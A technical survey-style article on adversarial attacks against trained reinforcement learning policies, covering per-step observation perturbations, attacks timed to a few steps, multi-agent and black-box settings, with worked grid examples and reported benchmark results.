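# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning policies with few time steps, several agents or limited data

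## The per-step observation attack and three ways to depart from it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns whatever the agent observes into an action. Such policies can play Atari games and Go, steer simulated cars and keep four-legged robots upright. Most are neural networks, and they share a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers: a change to the input too small for a person to notice can completely alter the output.

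An adversarial attack exploits this or another weakness after training has ended. The policy under attack is the victim, and the program, person or other learned policy that chooses the interference is the adversary. The victim does not learn during the attack, which distinguishes these attacks from training-data poisoning.

Most research on adversarial attacks against reinforcement learning policies assumes an adversary who knows the victim's network parameters and can slightly alter every observation the victim receives. Few real adversaries would have the access this per-step attack requires. Some could interfere for only a few time steps. Some could not alter the victim's inputs and could only act as its opponent or teammate. Others would not know its parameters. Each of these cases drops a different assumption of the per-step attack.

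### Policies and values on a small grid

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition rule $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

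Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, illustrate the setting with a grid of cells. A simplified version is enough to define the terms. The agent moves one cell at a time. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Entering the trap gives a reward of −1, and the episode continues. The target is three cells above the agent, the trap is immediately to the agent's left, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The policy is to move into the target's column, then go up.

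The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. Going straight up earns a reward of 1 on the third move, so the return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows its policy, so the value of the starting cell is 0.81. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return for taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. Stepping left into the trap gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent four moves from the target, in a cell whose value is $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the Q-value of this step is $-1 + 0.9 \times 0.729$, or about −0.34. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state, which is about −1.15 for this step.

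### What the per-step adversary may change

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the standard adversary its mathematical form, which they call a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Write $h(s)$ for the observation that the adversary puts in place of the true state $s$. Three conditions define the attack:

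$$\|h(s)-s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h(s)), \qquad s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a).$$

The adversary changes each component of the observation, such as one pixel or one joint angle, by at most the perturbation size $\varepsilon$. The victim acts on the false observation, but the environment responds to that action from the true state, which the adversary has not touched. For example, a car with a false GPS reading plans its route from the wrong place, but its actual position is unchanged.

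On the grid, let $\varepsilon$ be one cell. The adversary makes the agent observe its position as one cell to the right of where it is. From there the target's column is one step to the left, so the policy moves left, and the agent lands in the trap. If the adversary then stops, the agent walks to the target and ends with a return of −0.34. But the adversary can instead leave the next observation unchanged, let the agent step back to its starting cell, and repeat the attack. The agent then enters the trap on every second move forever, and its return is $-1/(1-0.81)$, about −5.3. Without discounting, the loss is unbounded. In the original grid, which has several traps, the best adversary drives the victim's total reward to minus infinity.

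Zhang and colleagues built their grid without a neural network to separate the errors of a network that misinterprets its input from a flaw in the policy itself, which treats every observation as true. An adversary can exploit both. The 2020 paper gives an even smaller example, with three states, where the adversary reduces the best ordinary policy's return to zero while a policy that picks actions at random loses none of its return. Under this kind of attack, the best policy may have to be random, and sometimes no policy that reacts only to the current observation is best in every state.

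The damage also has an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues proved that the largest loss of value is at most a constant times the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the victim's action probabilities. The bound depends on $\varepsilon$ only through this change. It is also loose. With rewards no larger than 1 in absolute value and $\gamma = 0.9$, the constant is 182, but no attack could reduce the value by more than 20, so the bound is informative only when the action probabilities shift by less than about 0.11.

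### From a gradient to a perturbation

On a grid the adversary can try all the neighbouring cells. An Atari frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 components, and trial and error is hopeless. With white-box access, meaning access to the victim's network and parameters, calculus does the searching:

1. Choose a loss $J$ that grows as the victim's behaviour gets worse. A common choice grows as the victim's preferred action becomes less probable.
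2. Compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to the input. Training uses the same calculation with respect to the network's parameters; here those stay fixed, and the gradient shows how the loss responds to each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.

The result is the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde s = s + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J\big).$$

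To a first approximation, the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of all the partial derivatives. Thousands of individually negligible changes all raise the loss, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Huang and colleagues used this single step in the first per-step attack on reinforcement learning policies, published in 2017.

The approximation fails where the network is highly nonlinear, so a stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and brings the perturbation back within $\varepsilon$ if it exceeds that limit. To make the victim choose a target action, the adversary uses a loss that measures how far the victim is from choosing that action, and takes steps that reduce the loss instead of increasing it.

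Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each refinement strengthens the attack on two simulated four-legged robots. On Aliengo, with $\varepsilon = 0.025$, random noise reduced the victim's reward by 1.5 per cent, the single gradient step by 13 per cent, and twenty iterated steps by 25.5 per cent. On ANYmal, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the reductions were 1.4, 20.6 and 35.8 per cent. Their own attack, STAR, also learns which parts of the observation to perturb, and it reduced the reward by 33.9 per cent on Aliengo and 45.4 per cent on ANYmal.

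The choice of loss also matters. Some attacks push the victim towards the action with the lowest Q-value, and others move its action probabilities as far as possible from their original values. All of these attacks treat each time step separately. They ignore how the victim's current action affects later steps, and a victim that takes its second-best action at every step may still do quite well.

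### The strongest adversary is itself a learner

To plan ahead, the adversary has to solve a reinforcement learning problem of its own. From where it stands, the fixed victim and the environment together form one larger environment. Its state is the true state $s$, its action is the false observation $\hat s$ it hands over, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

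$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),$$

that is, the victim's response to the false observation, followed by the environment's response to the victim. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is an ordinary Markov decision process and that its optimal policy is the strongest per-step adversary. The victim's value under that adversary satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B_\varepsilon(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big),$$

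where $B_\varepsilon(s)$ is the set of observations within $\varepsilon$ of $s$. Except for the minimum, which runs over false observations, this is the textbook equation for evaluating a policy. Repeated application from any starting guess converges to the answer. On the small grid it gives the −5.3 found above.

The 2021 follow-up paper turned the result into a practical attack, usually known as SA-RL, which represents the adversary as a neural network and trains it with any standard algorithm. Zhang and colleagues found that the best earlier attack made simulated walkers stop, while SA-RL made them run the wrong way and collect large negative rewards. SA-RL doesn't need the victim's gradients, because it only has to run the victim and observe what it does. Its weakness is that each of the adversary's actions is an entire observation, and learning to choose thousands of pixel values by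 trial and error is far harder than learning to play the game.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, found a way round this. Showing the victim $h(s)$ in place of $s$ has exactly the effect of replacing its action probabilities $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ with $\pi(\cdot\mid h(s))$. What the adversary really chooses, then, is a change in behaviour, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. Their attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), splits the work in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, looks at the true state and picks a direction in which to push the victim's action probabilities. An "actor", which does no learning, searches for the observation within $\varepsilon$ that pushes them furthest that way. If the victim always takes its most probable action, the direction is just a target action $\hat a$, and the actor solves

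$$\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B_\varepsilon(s)}\Big(\pi(\hat a\mid\tilde s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\Big),$$

which is the targeted gradient attack of the previous section. On the grid, the director would ask for "left" and the actor would answer with the cell to the right. After each step the director receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed and updates itself.

Sun and colleagues proved that an optimal director paired with an exact actor is an optimal adversary. In practice, the actor only approximates its answer with gradient steps, so the guarantee applies to the formulation and not to any particular run. The actor also needs white-box access, so the split gives up SA-RL's main convenience.

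The results reported for PA-AD became a reference point. A DQN victim, which learns Q-values and takes the action with the highest one, normally scores 21 at Pong, the maximum. With $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, PA-AD lowered its score to −21, the minimum. Random noise of that size had no effect, the single-step gradient attack lowered the score to −10, and SA-RL, given as many training steps as PA-AD, lowered it only to 20. In Ant, a simulated four-legged body whose observation has 111 numbers, the victim was trained with PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly. At $\varepsilon = 0.15$, PA-AD lowered its score from 5,687 to −2,580, while SA-RL lowered it to −872. But on HalfCheetah, whose observation has only 17 numbers, SA-RL was the stronger attack, lowering the score to −660 compared with −356 for PA-AD.

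The Pong perturbation of 0.0002 is too small to represent in an ordinary 8-bit image. Pixel values in Pong run from 0 to 1, so one grey level is about 0.004, or twenty times the perturbation. An adversary would have to change the network's numerical input directly, which requires much stronger access than tampering with a camera or a screen.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

Recent work has pushed the per-step attack in several directions. One is memory on the adversary's side. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PA-AD and its relatives choose each perturbation without regard to the previous ones, and they built an attack, AAT, that reads the whole recent sequence. It starts from a stock of recorded attacks, which can be as crude as random noise. From these it estimates the advantage $A$ of each perturbation, meaning how much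 more it hurt the victim than could be expected in that state, and then compresses the estimate to

$$\tilde A=\frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|},$$

which can never exceed $1/\lambda$ in size, so that a few wild overestimates do not dominate. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then learns to produce the next perturbation from past states, actions and perturbations. It looks back over several windows of different length at once. During the attack a further network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it in a single pass, with no gradient search.

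In the Atari game Breakout, a PPO victim scored 427 without attack. With white-box access, AAT reduced the score to 7, compared with 41 for the single gradient step and 66 for PA-AD. When the adversary had no access to the victim and computed its perturbations on a substitute policy, the scores were 20 for AAT, 130 for the single gradient step and 100 for PA-AD. With white-box access to a DQN victim, however, another learned attack reduced the score to 6.4, slightly lower than AAT's 6.6.

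In these results, PA-AD was weaker than the single gradient step against all four white-box victims, but Sun and colleagues had found it stronger than single-step attacks in every Atari game they tried, including Breakout. The two teams limited the perturbation differently, one by the largest change to any pixel and the other by the overall length of the change, which may explain the disagreement. Attacks that involve training are also sensitive to how well they are tuned, so a ranking of attacks from a single paper is weak evidence.

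When the victim reacts only to its current input, the adversary's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Memory therefore gives the adversary no advantage in principle, so AAT's lead probably means that it is easier to train well. A victim that remembers past observations, however, can notice patterns in the tampering and exploit them. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) offers the first algorithm for computing approximate equilibria of the resulting game.

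A second line of work departs from the limit on perturbation size. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a perturbation within $\varepsilon$ barely changes what an image shows. At $\varepsilon = 15/255$ the noise is visible, but the pedestrians at the crossing are still there, and a defence that uses earlier frames to clean images can remove the noise. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images, to produce false observations that look natural and fit the recent past. One version deletes the pedestrians, and the other shows the victim a fabricated drive in which the car has already passed the crossing. In the game Freeway, a victim with this kind of image-cleaning defence scored 29 under PA-AD at $\varepsilon = 15/255$, but 22 and 11 under the two versions of SHIFT. An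 undefended victim under no attack scores 34.

Other papers attack agents that use a learned model of their environment. *WMAttack* (2026) automates the search over attack types and settings against such agents, and *CIVA* (2026) includes PA-AD among its comparisons. The PA-AD described in *CIVA* outputs the perturbation directly, without a separate director, which makes it closer to SA-RL. The name "PA-AD" therefore does not always refer to the same attack in later papers.

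### The adversary's assumptions as dials

The per-step attack fixes four things that could each be otherwise: how many steps the adversary may attack, how large a change it may make, through which channel it acts, and what it knows. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 57 papers on attacks and defences, treat these as separate parameters. Their formal model gives an attack a tempo (at which states it strikes), a magnitude, and a scope (which parts of the observation it touches). For the channel they distinguish five "attack vectors":

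- action perturbation, which alters the action after the victim has chosen it;
- observation perturbation, the channel of the per-step attack;
- communication perturbation, which intercepts and changes messages between agents;
- malicious communications, in which the adversary sends new messages of its own;
- natural adversarial examples, in which the adversary acts in the environment by its ordinary rules and so brings about situations the victim handles badly.

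They add a third level of attacker knowledge to white-box and black-box (without access to the victim's network and parameters). Attacks at this level, such as rotating the victim's camera image, use no information about the victim.

Sun and colleagues had already listed attacks on limited steps, in multi-agent settings and with limited access to data as problems related to their own. The table shows where each falls on the four dials.

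| Attack | Steps | Size of change | Channel | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step attack | Every step | At most ε | Observation | Usually white-box |
| Few time steps | At most K per episode | At most ε at each attacked step | Mostly observation | Usually white-box |
| Other agents: behaviour | Any step | No ε; any legal move | Another agent's behaviour | Often black-box, with practice against the victim |
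| Other agents: team members and messages | Any or chosen steps | ε, or no limit for a new message | A team member's observations, actions or messages | Either |
| Limited data | Every step or chosen steps | At most ε | Observation | Black-box, often with a proxy model |

The first departure limits how many steps the adversary may attack in an episode. This limit, K, is its step budget, and the adversary now needs a timing rule to decide which steps to attack. On the small grid, a budget of one lowers the victim's return by 1.15, and an unlimited budget lowers it by about 6.1. In real environments, the effect of limiting the steps varies widely. When Sun and colleagues let the pedestrian-deleting version of SHIFT attack only a quarter of the steps, an undefended DQN victim still lost at Pong by almost the full margin (−20.8). In the shooting game Doom, the same restriction made the attack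 nearly harmless. The victim scored 55, compared with 75 without an attack and −354 when every step could be attacked. The imaginary-drive version also has a quarter-of-the-steps setting, but it keeps showing the victim invented frames between its "attacks", so the victim's view is false on far more than a quarter of the steps.

Attacks through other agents change the channel the adversary perturbs, which also changes what the size limit means. Some stay close to the per-step model. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the adversary adds bounded noise to the observations of compromised team members. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the limit to actions, so the adversary can change the victim's chosen action by at most $\varepsilon$. A size limit is harder to apply to messages. Standen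 and colleagues note that people may be unable to read the messages that learned agents exchange, so an adversary has little reason to keep its changes small. In *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), the adversary also chooses which message and which victim to attack.

An adversary that only plays against the victim has no $\varepsilon$. It changes the environment, and the victim still observes that environment accurately. This matters for the defender, because Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent learning to cope with a fixed opponent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, whereas an agent learning to cope with fixed tampering of its observations has a harder problem, since it can no longer be sure which state it is in.

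The third departure reduces the adversary's knowledge, which has several parts that can vary separately. SA-RL counts as black-box because it doesn't use the victim's internals, but it needs to run the victim for a great many episodes and see its rewards. The black-box adversary of He and colleagues has no access to the victim's internals and trains a substitute instead, but it can still practise freely in the untampered environment. An adversary with a handful of recorded observations and no simulator would also count as black-box, but it would be in a far worse position than either.

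## Choosing when to attack from the victim's own action preferences

An adversary with a small step budget has to decide where to spend it. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote this decision down as an optimisation problem. For an episode of $L$ steps, let the switch $b_t$ be 1 if the adversary attacks at step $t$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\delta_t$ be the perturbation it adds when it attacks. The adversary solves

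$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} R(\bar s_1,\dots,\bar s_L)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar s_t=s_t+b_t\delta_t,\quad b_t\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_t b_t\le K,$$

where $R$ is the victim's expected return and $K$ is the step budget. With $K=L$ and a size limit on each $\delta_t$, this is the per-step attack again.

An adversary that chooses whether to attack at each of $L$ time steps has $2^L$ possible schedules. Limiting it to five attacks in a 500-step episode still leaves about 255 billion schedules, each with its own perturbations to optimise. The adversary also cannot score the steps one at a time, because an attack at step 10 changes the states the victim meets from step 11 onwards.

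In a small, known environment the count of schedules overstates the difficulty. The adversary can wait and decide in each state, knowing how many attacks it has left. Write $V_k(s)$ for the victim's expected return from $s$ when $k$ attacks remain, and $Q_k(s,a)$ for the same quantity after the victim takes action $a$. Then

$$V_k(s)=\min\Big\{\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q_k(s,a),\;\; \min_{\hat s\in B_\varepsilon(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\,Q_{k-1}(s,a)\Big\}.$$

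The adversary compares waiting (left) with attacking now (right). On the small grid from the previous section, this gives the victim a return of 0.81 with no attacks, −0.34 with one and −1.28 with two. Atari games have far too many states for this calculation, so Lin and colleagues used a heuristic.

Their heuristic uses a timing rule to choose which steps to attack and a separate procedure to compute the perturbation at those steps. For the perturbation, they used a method by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that makes a network give a chosen output. They chose the victim's least preferred action as the target. They stopped the search once no pixel differed by more than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is slightly under two grey levels.

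### Fixed intervals and the value rule

The simplest timing rule is to attack every $N$ steps. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tried this on Pong with $N=10$, using the single gradient step with $\varepsilon=0.001$. They had trained the victim with A3C, which learns a policy together with an estimate of each state's value. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little damage. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame. This saves computation, but the adversary still alters every frame.

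Under their other rule, the adversary attacks only when the victim's value estimate for the unaltered frame exceeds a threshold of 1.4. They reasoned that a high value means a reward is close. This rule took about 120 attacks per episode, compared with 125 for the fixed interval, and was much more effective.

A high value is still an imperfect sign of a good moment to attack, because it measures how well things are going for the victim, not how much depends on the next action. In the grid, the starting cell has a value of 0.81 and lies next to the trap, so a wrong step there can lower the victim's return by 1.15. The cell just below the target has a value of 1, but a wrong step there only delays the reward by two moves and lowers the return by 0.19. With a threshold of 0.85, the adversary would skip the starting cell and attack after the victim was out of danger.

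*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) still includes attacks at fixed intervals in its benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, along with attacks on only the first or second half of an episode. Across four agents and 20 simulated control tasks, early or frequent perturbations were especially harmful. These agents carry an internal state from one step to the next, so a false frame can affect decisions well after the attack stops.

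### The preference gap

Lin and colleagues looked for moments when the victim cares which action it takes. Their measure is the gap between the largest and the smallest action probability,

$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s),$$

and the adversary attacks whenever $c(s)\ge\beta$ for some threshold $\beta$. They named the result the strategically-timed attack.

In Pong with three moves, a trained victim might give probability 0.90 to up, 0.07 to staying still and 0.03 to down when the ball is about to reach the paddle, so $c(s)=0.87$. When the ball is at the far side of the screen, the probabilities might be 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so $c(s)=0.03$. With $\beta=0.5$, the adversary attacks in the first case and waits in the second. In a real episode shown by Lin and colleagues, a perturbation at step 84, when $c(s)$ was above the threshold, turned the paddle the wrong way and the victim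 missed the ball. A perturbation at step 25, when $c(s)$ was below the threshold, did not reduce the victim's reward.

A DQN victim has Q-values instead of probabilities, so they first convert these with the softmax function:

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/T}},$$

and take the gap between the largest and smallest $p$. The temperature $T$, which they set to 1, controls how sharply differences in Q-value turn into differences in probability.

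This conversion makes the measure depend on the scale of the rewards. The softmax gap is 0.23 in the grid's starting cell and 0.05 just below the target, so a threshold of 0.1 triggers an attack only in the starting cell. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the victim's behavior unchanged but raises the gaps to 0.70 and 0.59, so the same threshold triggers an attack in both cells. Anyone using the rule has to tune $\beta$ again for each game and each kind of victim.

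Equivalent actions can also lower $c(s)$. Kos and Song point out that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects. A victim that assigns a 90 per cent probability to moving up may split it equally between two equivalent actions, giving each 0.45. If the other four actions share the rest equally, $c(s)$ drops to 0.425, below the threshold of 0.5, although the moment is just as critical.

### Later threshold rules

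Several later rules keep the threshold but compare a different quantity with it. Standen and colleagues collect the formulas in their 2026 paper on messages between agents, writing them in terms of logits, the raw numbers a network outputs for each action, which in a DQN victim are the Q-values. They credit the gap between the two best actions to Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, a study of controllers for electricity grids. They credit the maximum logit, the spread, the skew and the max-min ratio to Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Critical State Detection for Adversarial Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also restate Lin's rule as a gap between logits, which differs slightly from the original.

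*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses normalised entropy to choose when to attack. This measures how evenly the victim's policy spreads probability over the $m$ available actions, from 0 when one action has all the probability to 1 when all actions are equally likely. The adversary attacks when the entropy is low.

The table shows each quantity for the two grid cells, calculated from the Q-values of the four possible moves. These Q-values are 0.81, 0.656, 0.656 and −0.344 in the starting cell, and 1, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.81 in the cell just below the target.

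| Quantity | Formula | Starting cell (a wrong step costs up to 1.15) | Cell below the target (a wrong step costs 0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst, on logits | $\max Q-\min Q$ | 1.15 | 0.19 |
| Gap between best and worst, after softmax | $\max p-\min p$ | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Gap between the two best | $\max Q-\max_2 Q$ | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Maximum logit | $\max Q$ | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Spread ("variance") | $\sigma(Q)$, the standard deviation | 0.46 | 0.08 |
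| Skew | $3(\mathrm{mean}\,Q-\mathrm{median}\,Q)/\sigma(Q)$ | −1.38 | 1.73 |
| Max-min ratio | $\max Q/(1+\min Q)$ | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| Entropy (attack when low) | $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)/\log m$ | 0.949 | 0.997 |

Three of the rules rank the cells in the wrong order. The skew is high when one action stands out as better than the rest, and low when one stands out as worse, which is the dangerous case here. For a Q-learning victim, the maximum logit is the victim's estimate of the state's value, so the maximum-logit rule is the same as Kos and Song's value rule and has the same weakness.

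The gap between the two best actions is a defensible timing measure if the adversary can dislodge the victim's preferred action but cannot choose the replacement. In the starting cell, the second-best move is only 0.15 worse than the best, and that may be all the damage such an adversary does. The gap between the best and worst actions suits an adversary that can force the worst action. The right timing rule therefore depends on what the perturbation can achieve, and deciding when to attack separately from how to attack ignores this.

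The softmax gap at the trap cell is 0.20, almost as high as at the starting cell, because an agent that stepped further left would have to cross the trap again on its way back. But with $\varepsilon$ at one cell, no false observation makes the agent step left from there. The adversary can at most make it go up before going right, which is just as quick, so the attack is wasted.

Some of the formulas are also unreliable for certain networks. Adding the same constant to every logit of a policy network leaves its probabilities unchanged but alters the maximum logit and the max-min ratio, so neither has a fixed meaning for such a victim. The ratio also grows without bound as the lowest logit approaches −1, and changes sign when that logit falls below −1.

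### What the experiments found

Lin and colleagues tested the preference gap on DQN and A3C victims in each of five Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command). They varied $\beta$, recorded the victim's reward at each resulting attack rate, and looked for the lowest rate that did as much damage as attacking every step. That rate averaged 25 per cent of steps. The DQN victims were more vulnerable in most of the games, though not in Pong.

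Attacking only a quarter of the steps still means 250 attacks in an episode of 1,000 steps. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found in a direct comparison that an attack that plans ahead can manage with far fewer. Attacking a quarter of the steps may also match attacking every step partly because the score in Pong can't fall below −21. Once the victim is losing every point, further attacks can't make its score any worse.

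Qu and colleagues attacked far fewer frames, and altered only a few pixels in each. They tested victims trained with DQN and with three methods that output action probabilities directly, on six Atari games. In Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of about 535 cut the DQN victim's score from 224 to 13.7. The player has five lives and loses one for each missed ball, so six frames is roughly one per life. A PPO victim also lost much of its score, with 27 frames attacked.

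The adversary in these experiments can change only a few pixels, but it can set each one to any value from black to white. The count of six frames is a safer figure than the percentage, because successful attacks end the game sooner and so reduce the total number of frames.

To show that the rule's timing matters, an experiment has to compare the rule with about the same number of attacks at moments chosen some other way. Kos and Song made this comparison, with 120 attacks against 125, but only for one game and one training method. Lin and colleagues compared their rule with attacking at every step, and Qu and colleagues compared different thresholds of their own rule. The latter two studies show that a few attacks can be enough, but they are weaker evidence that the chosen moments were the best ones.

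The preference gap performed less well in a 2026 comparison on Breakout by He and colleagues, which also included an attack they call Skip, based on Kos and Song's work. With white-box access, a single gradient step at every frame left the four victims with scores between 34 and 41. Skip left them with 31 to 39, and the preference gap with 44 to 58. He and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of locating critical states, although in their results Skip did slightly better than the every-step attack against three of the four victims.

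When He and colleagues computed the attacks on a substitute policy, the order reversed. The victim scored 118 to 130 under the every-step attack, 88 to 95 under Skip, and 68 to 70 under the preference-gap attack. An adversary allowed to attack at every step can still leave some frames alone, so with ideal perturbations a larger budget can never do less damage. The reversal therefore suggests that the perturbations were not ideal. Some of those computed on the substitute probably did nothing or even helped the victim, and the timed attacks may also have used a better method of computing perturbations.

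### What the rules take for granted

All these rules require access to the victim's outputs. The value rule needs the victim's value estimate, and the attack by Lin and colleagues also needs gradients to compute the perturbation. The attack by Qu and colleagues needs only action probabilities, which the adversary reads after submitting inputs to the victim. It uses a genetic algorithm to search for the pixels to change, which can take up to 400 queries per attacked frame, all before the victim acts. If the victim reveals only its chosen action, the adversary has to estimate all the quantities in the table from a proxy model.

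The preference gap also requires discrete actions. A robot's policy typically outputs the centre and width of a bell curve over joint torques, which has no least likely action. The curve's entropy is defined but depends only on its width, which many policies keep constant. In continuous-control tests by He and colleagues, both Skip and the preference gap did worse than the other attacks. In *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021) criticise the earlier heuristics for lacking a theoretical basis and instead train a timing strategy for continuous control. They report that it does more damage than attacking at every step.

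A more basic assumption is that the victim's preferences reflect what matters. The gap measures the victim's confidence, which tracks how much the choice of action matters only if training has gone well. A policy that always picks one action with certainty has $c(s)=1$ everywhere, so the rule cannot distinguish between states. Lin and colleagues also use the victim's preferences to identify the worst action. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly argues that early untargeted attacks, timed or not, may miss the most damaging action because they usually don't look ahead. When Standen and colleagues applied threshold rules to messages between agents, some attacks raised the team's reward, which could not happen if the victims' preferred actions were always the best ones.

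The threshold controls the number of attacks only indirectly. Lin and colleagues say that $\beta$ is related to the step budget, but their experiments vary $\beta$ and measure the resulting attack rate. Standen and colleagues tried to set thresholds in advance from episodes without attacks, and found the actual rates hard to control. Each attack changes which states the victim visits next, and therefore how often the quantity crosses the threshold and triggers another attack. To compare the rules fairly, Standen and colleagues had to group episodes by their actual attack rate.

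An adversary could keep to a strict budget by stopping after $K$ attacks, but with a fixed threshold it would use them on the first $K$ states that qualify, even if later ones were much better. According to the equation for $V_k(s)$, it should attack now only if this does more harm than keeping the attack for later. This comparison requires some forecast of future states, which the victim's current action preferences don't provide.

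## Choosing when to attack by prediction, planning or learning

In a known environment, the recursion for $V_k(s)$ gives this forecast exactly, because its state includes the number of attacks left. A car at a bend is therefore in a different state, with a different value, when the adversary still has an attack than when it has none.

### The exact solution for a known environment

The recursion for $V_k(s)$ has the adversary choose among false observations. It is often simpler to have it choose among actions. Suppose the victim always takes its most probable action, $\pi(s)$, and let $I(s)$ be the set of actions that some permitted perturbation can make it take instead. Let $r(s,a)$ be the expected reward for action $a$, and let $W_k(s)$ be the victim's expected return from $s$ when the adversary has $k$ attacks left and makes the best use of them. With no attacks left, $W_0(s)$ is the victim's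 ordinary value $V(s)$. Otherwise

$$W_k(s)=\min\Big\{r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,W_k(s'),\;\min_{a\in I(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{k-1}(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

The first expression is again the value of waiting, and the second is the value of attacking now. For $k=1$, the expression in square brackets is the Q-value of the forced action, which a DQN victim already estimates. The value of waiting is harder to obtain because it depends on $W_1$ in every state the victim may reach later.

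Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, derived a recursion of this form to help a decision maker plan for an environment that departs from its normal behaviour only a few times, such as a shop that has an occasional day of extreme demand. Their decision maker also picks the best action at every step. Fixing the victim's policy removes that choice and leaves $W_k$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the enlarged problem as a stack of $k+1$ copies of the state set, in which each departure moves the process to the next copy. With a budget of five, the attacker therefore computes six tables of values instead of searching through billions of schedules.

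This adversary decides as it goes, which makes it stronger than one that has to name the attacked states in advance. If an action leads at random to one of two states, the adversary can use its single attack in whichever one comes up. It is also easier to plan against. Mannor and colleagues solved their adaptive problem by working backwards from the last step, but proved that the problem is NP-hard, and so probably intractable in general, when the departures are fixed beforehand.

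The exact solution and the preference gap can select different steps to attack, as in this two-step drive. On a straight road, the victim chooses "fast" (reward 10) with probability 0.95 and "slow" (reward 4) with probability 0.05. At the next bend, it chooses "turn" with probability 0.70 and "go on" with probability 0.30. Both actions at the bend earn 1, but only "turn" leads to a final reward of 10. If the victim always takes its preferred action and rewards are not discounted, the return without an attack is 21.

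If the adversary has one attack, then at the bend $W_0=1+10=11$ and $W_1=\min\{11,1\}=1$. On the straight, waiting leaves the victim with $10+W_1=11$ and attacking leaves it with $4+W_0=15$. The adversary wants the victim's return to be low, so it waits and attacks at the bend. The preference gap is 0.90 on the straight and 0.40 at the bend, so a rule that attacks when the gap passes a threshold attacks on the straight and leaves the victim with 15. Changing the threshold does not help, because any threshold low enough to trigger an attack at the bend triggers one on the straight first.

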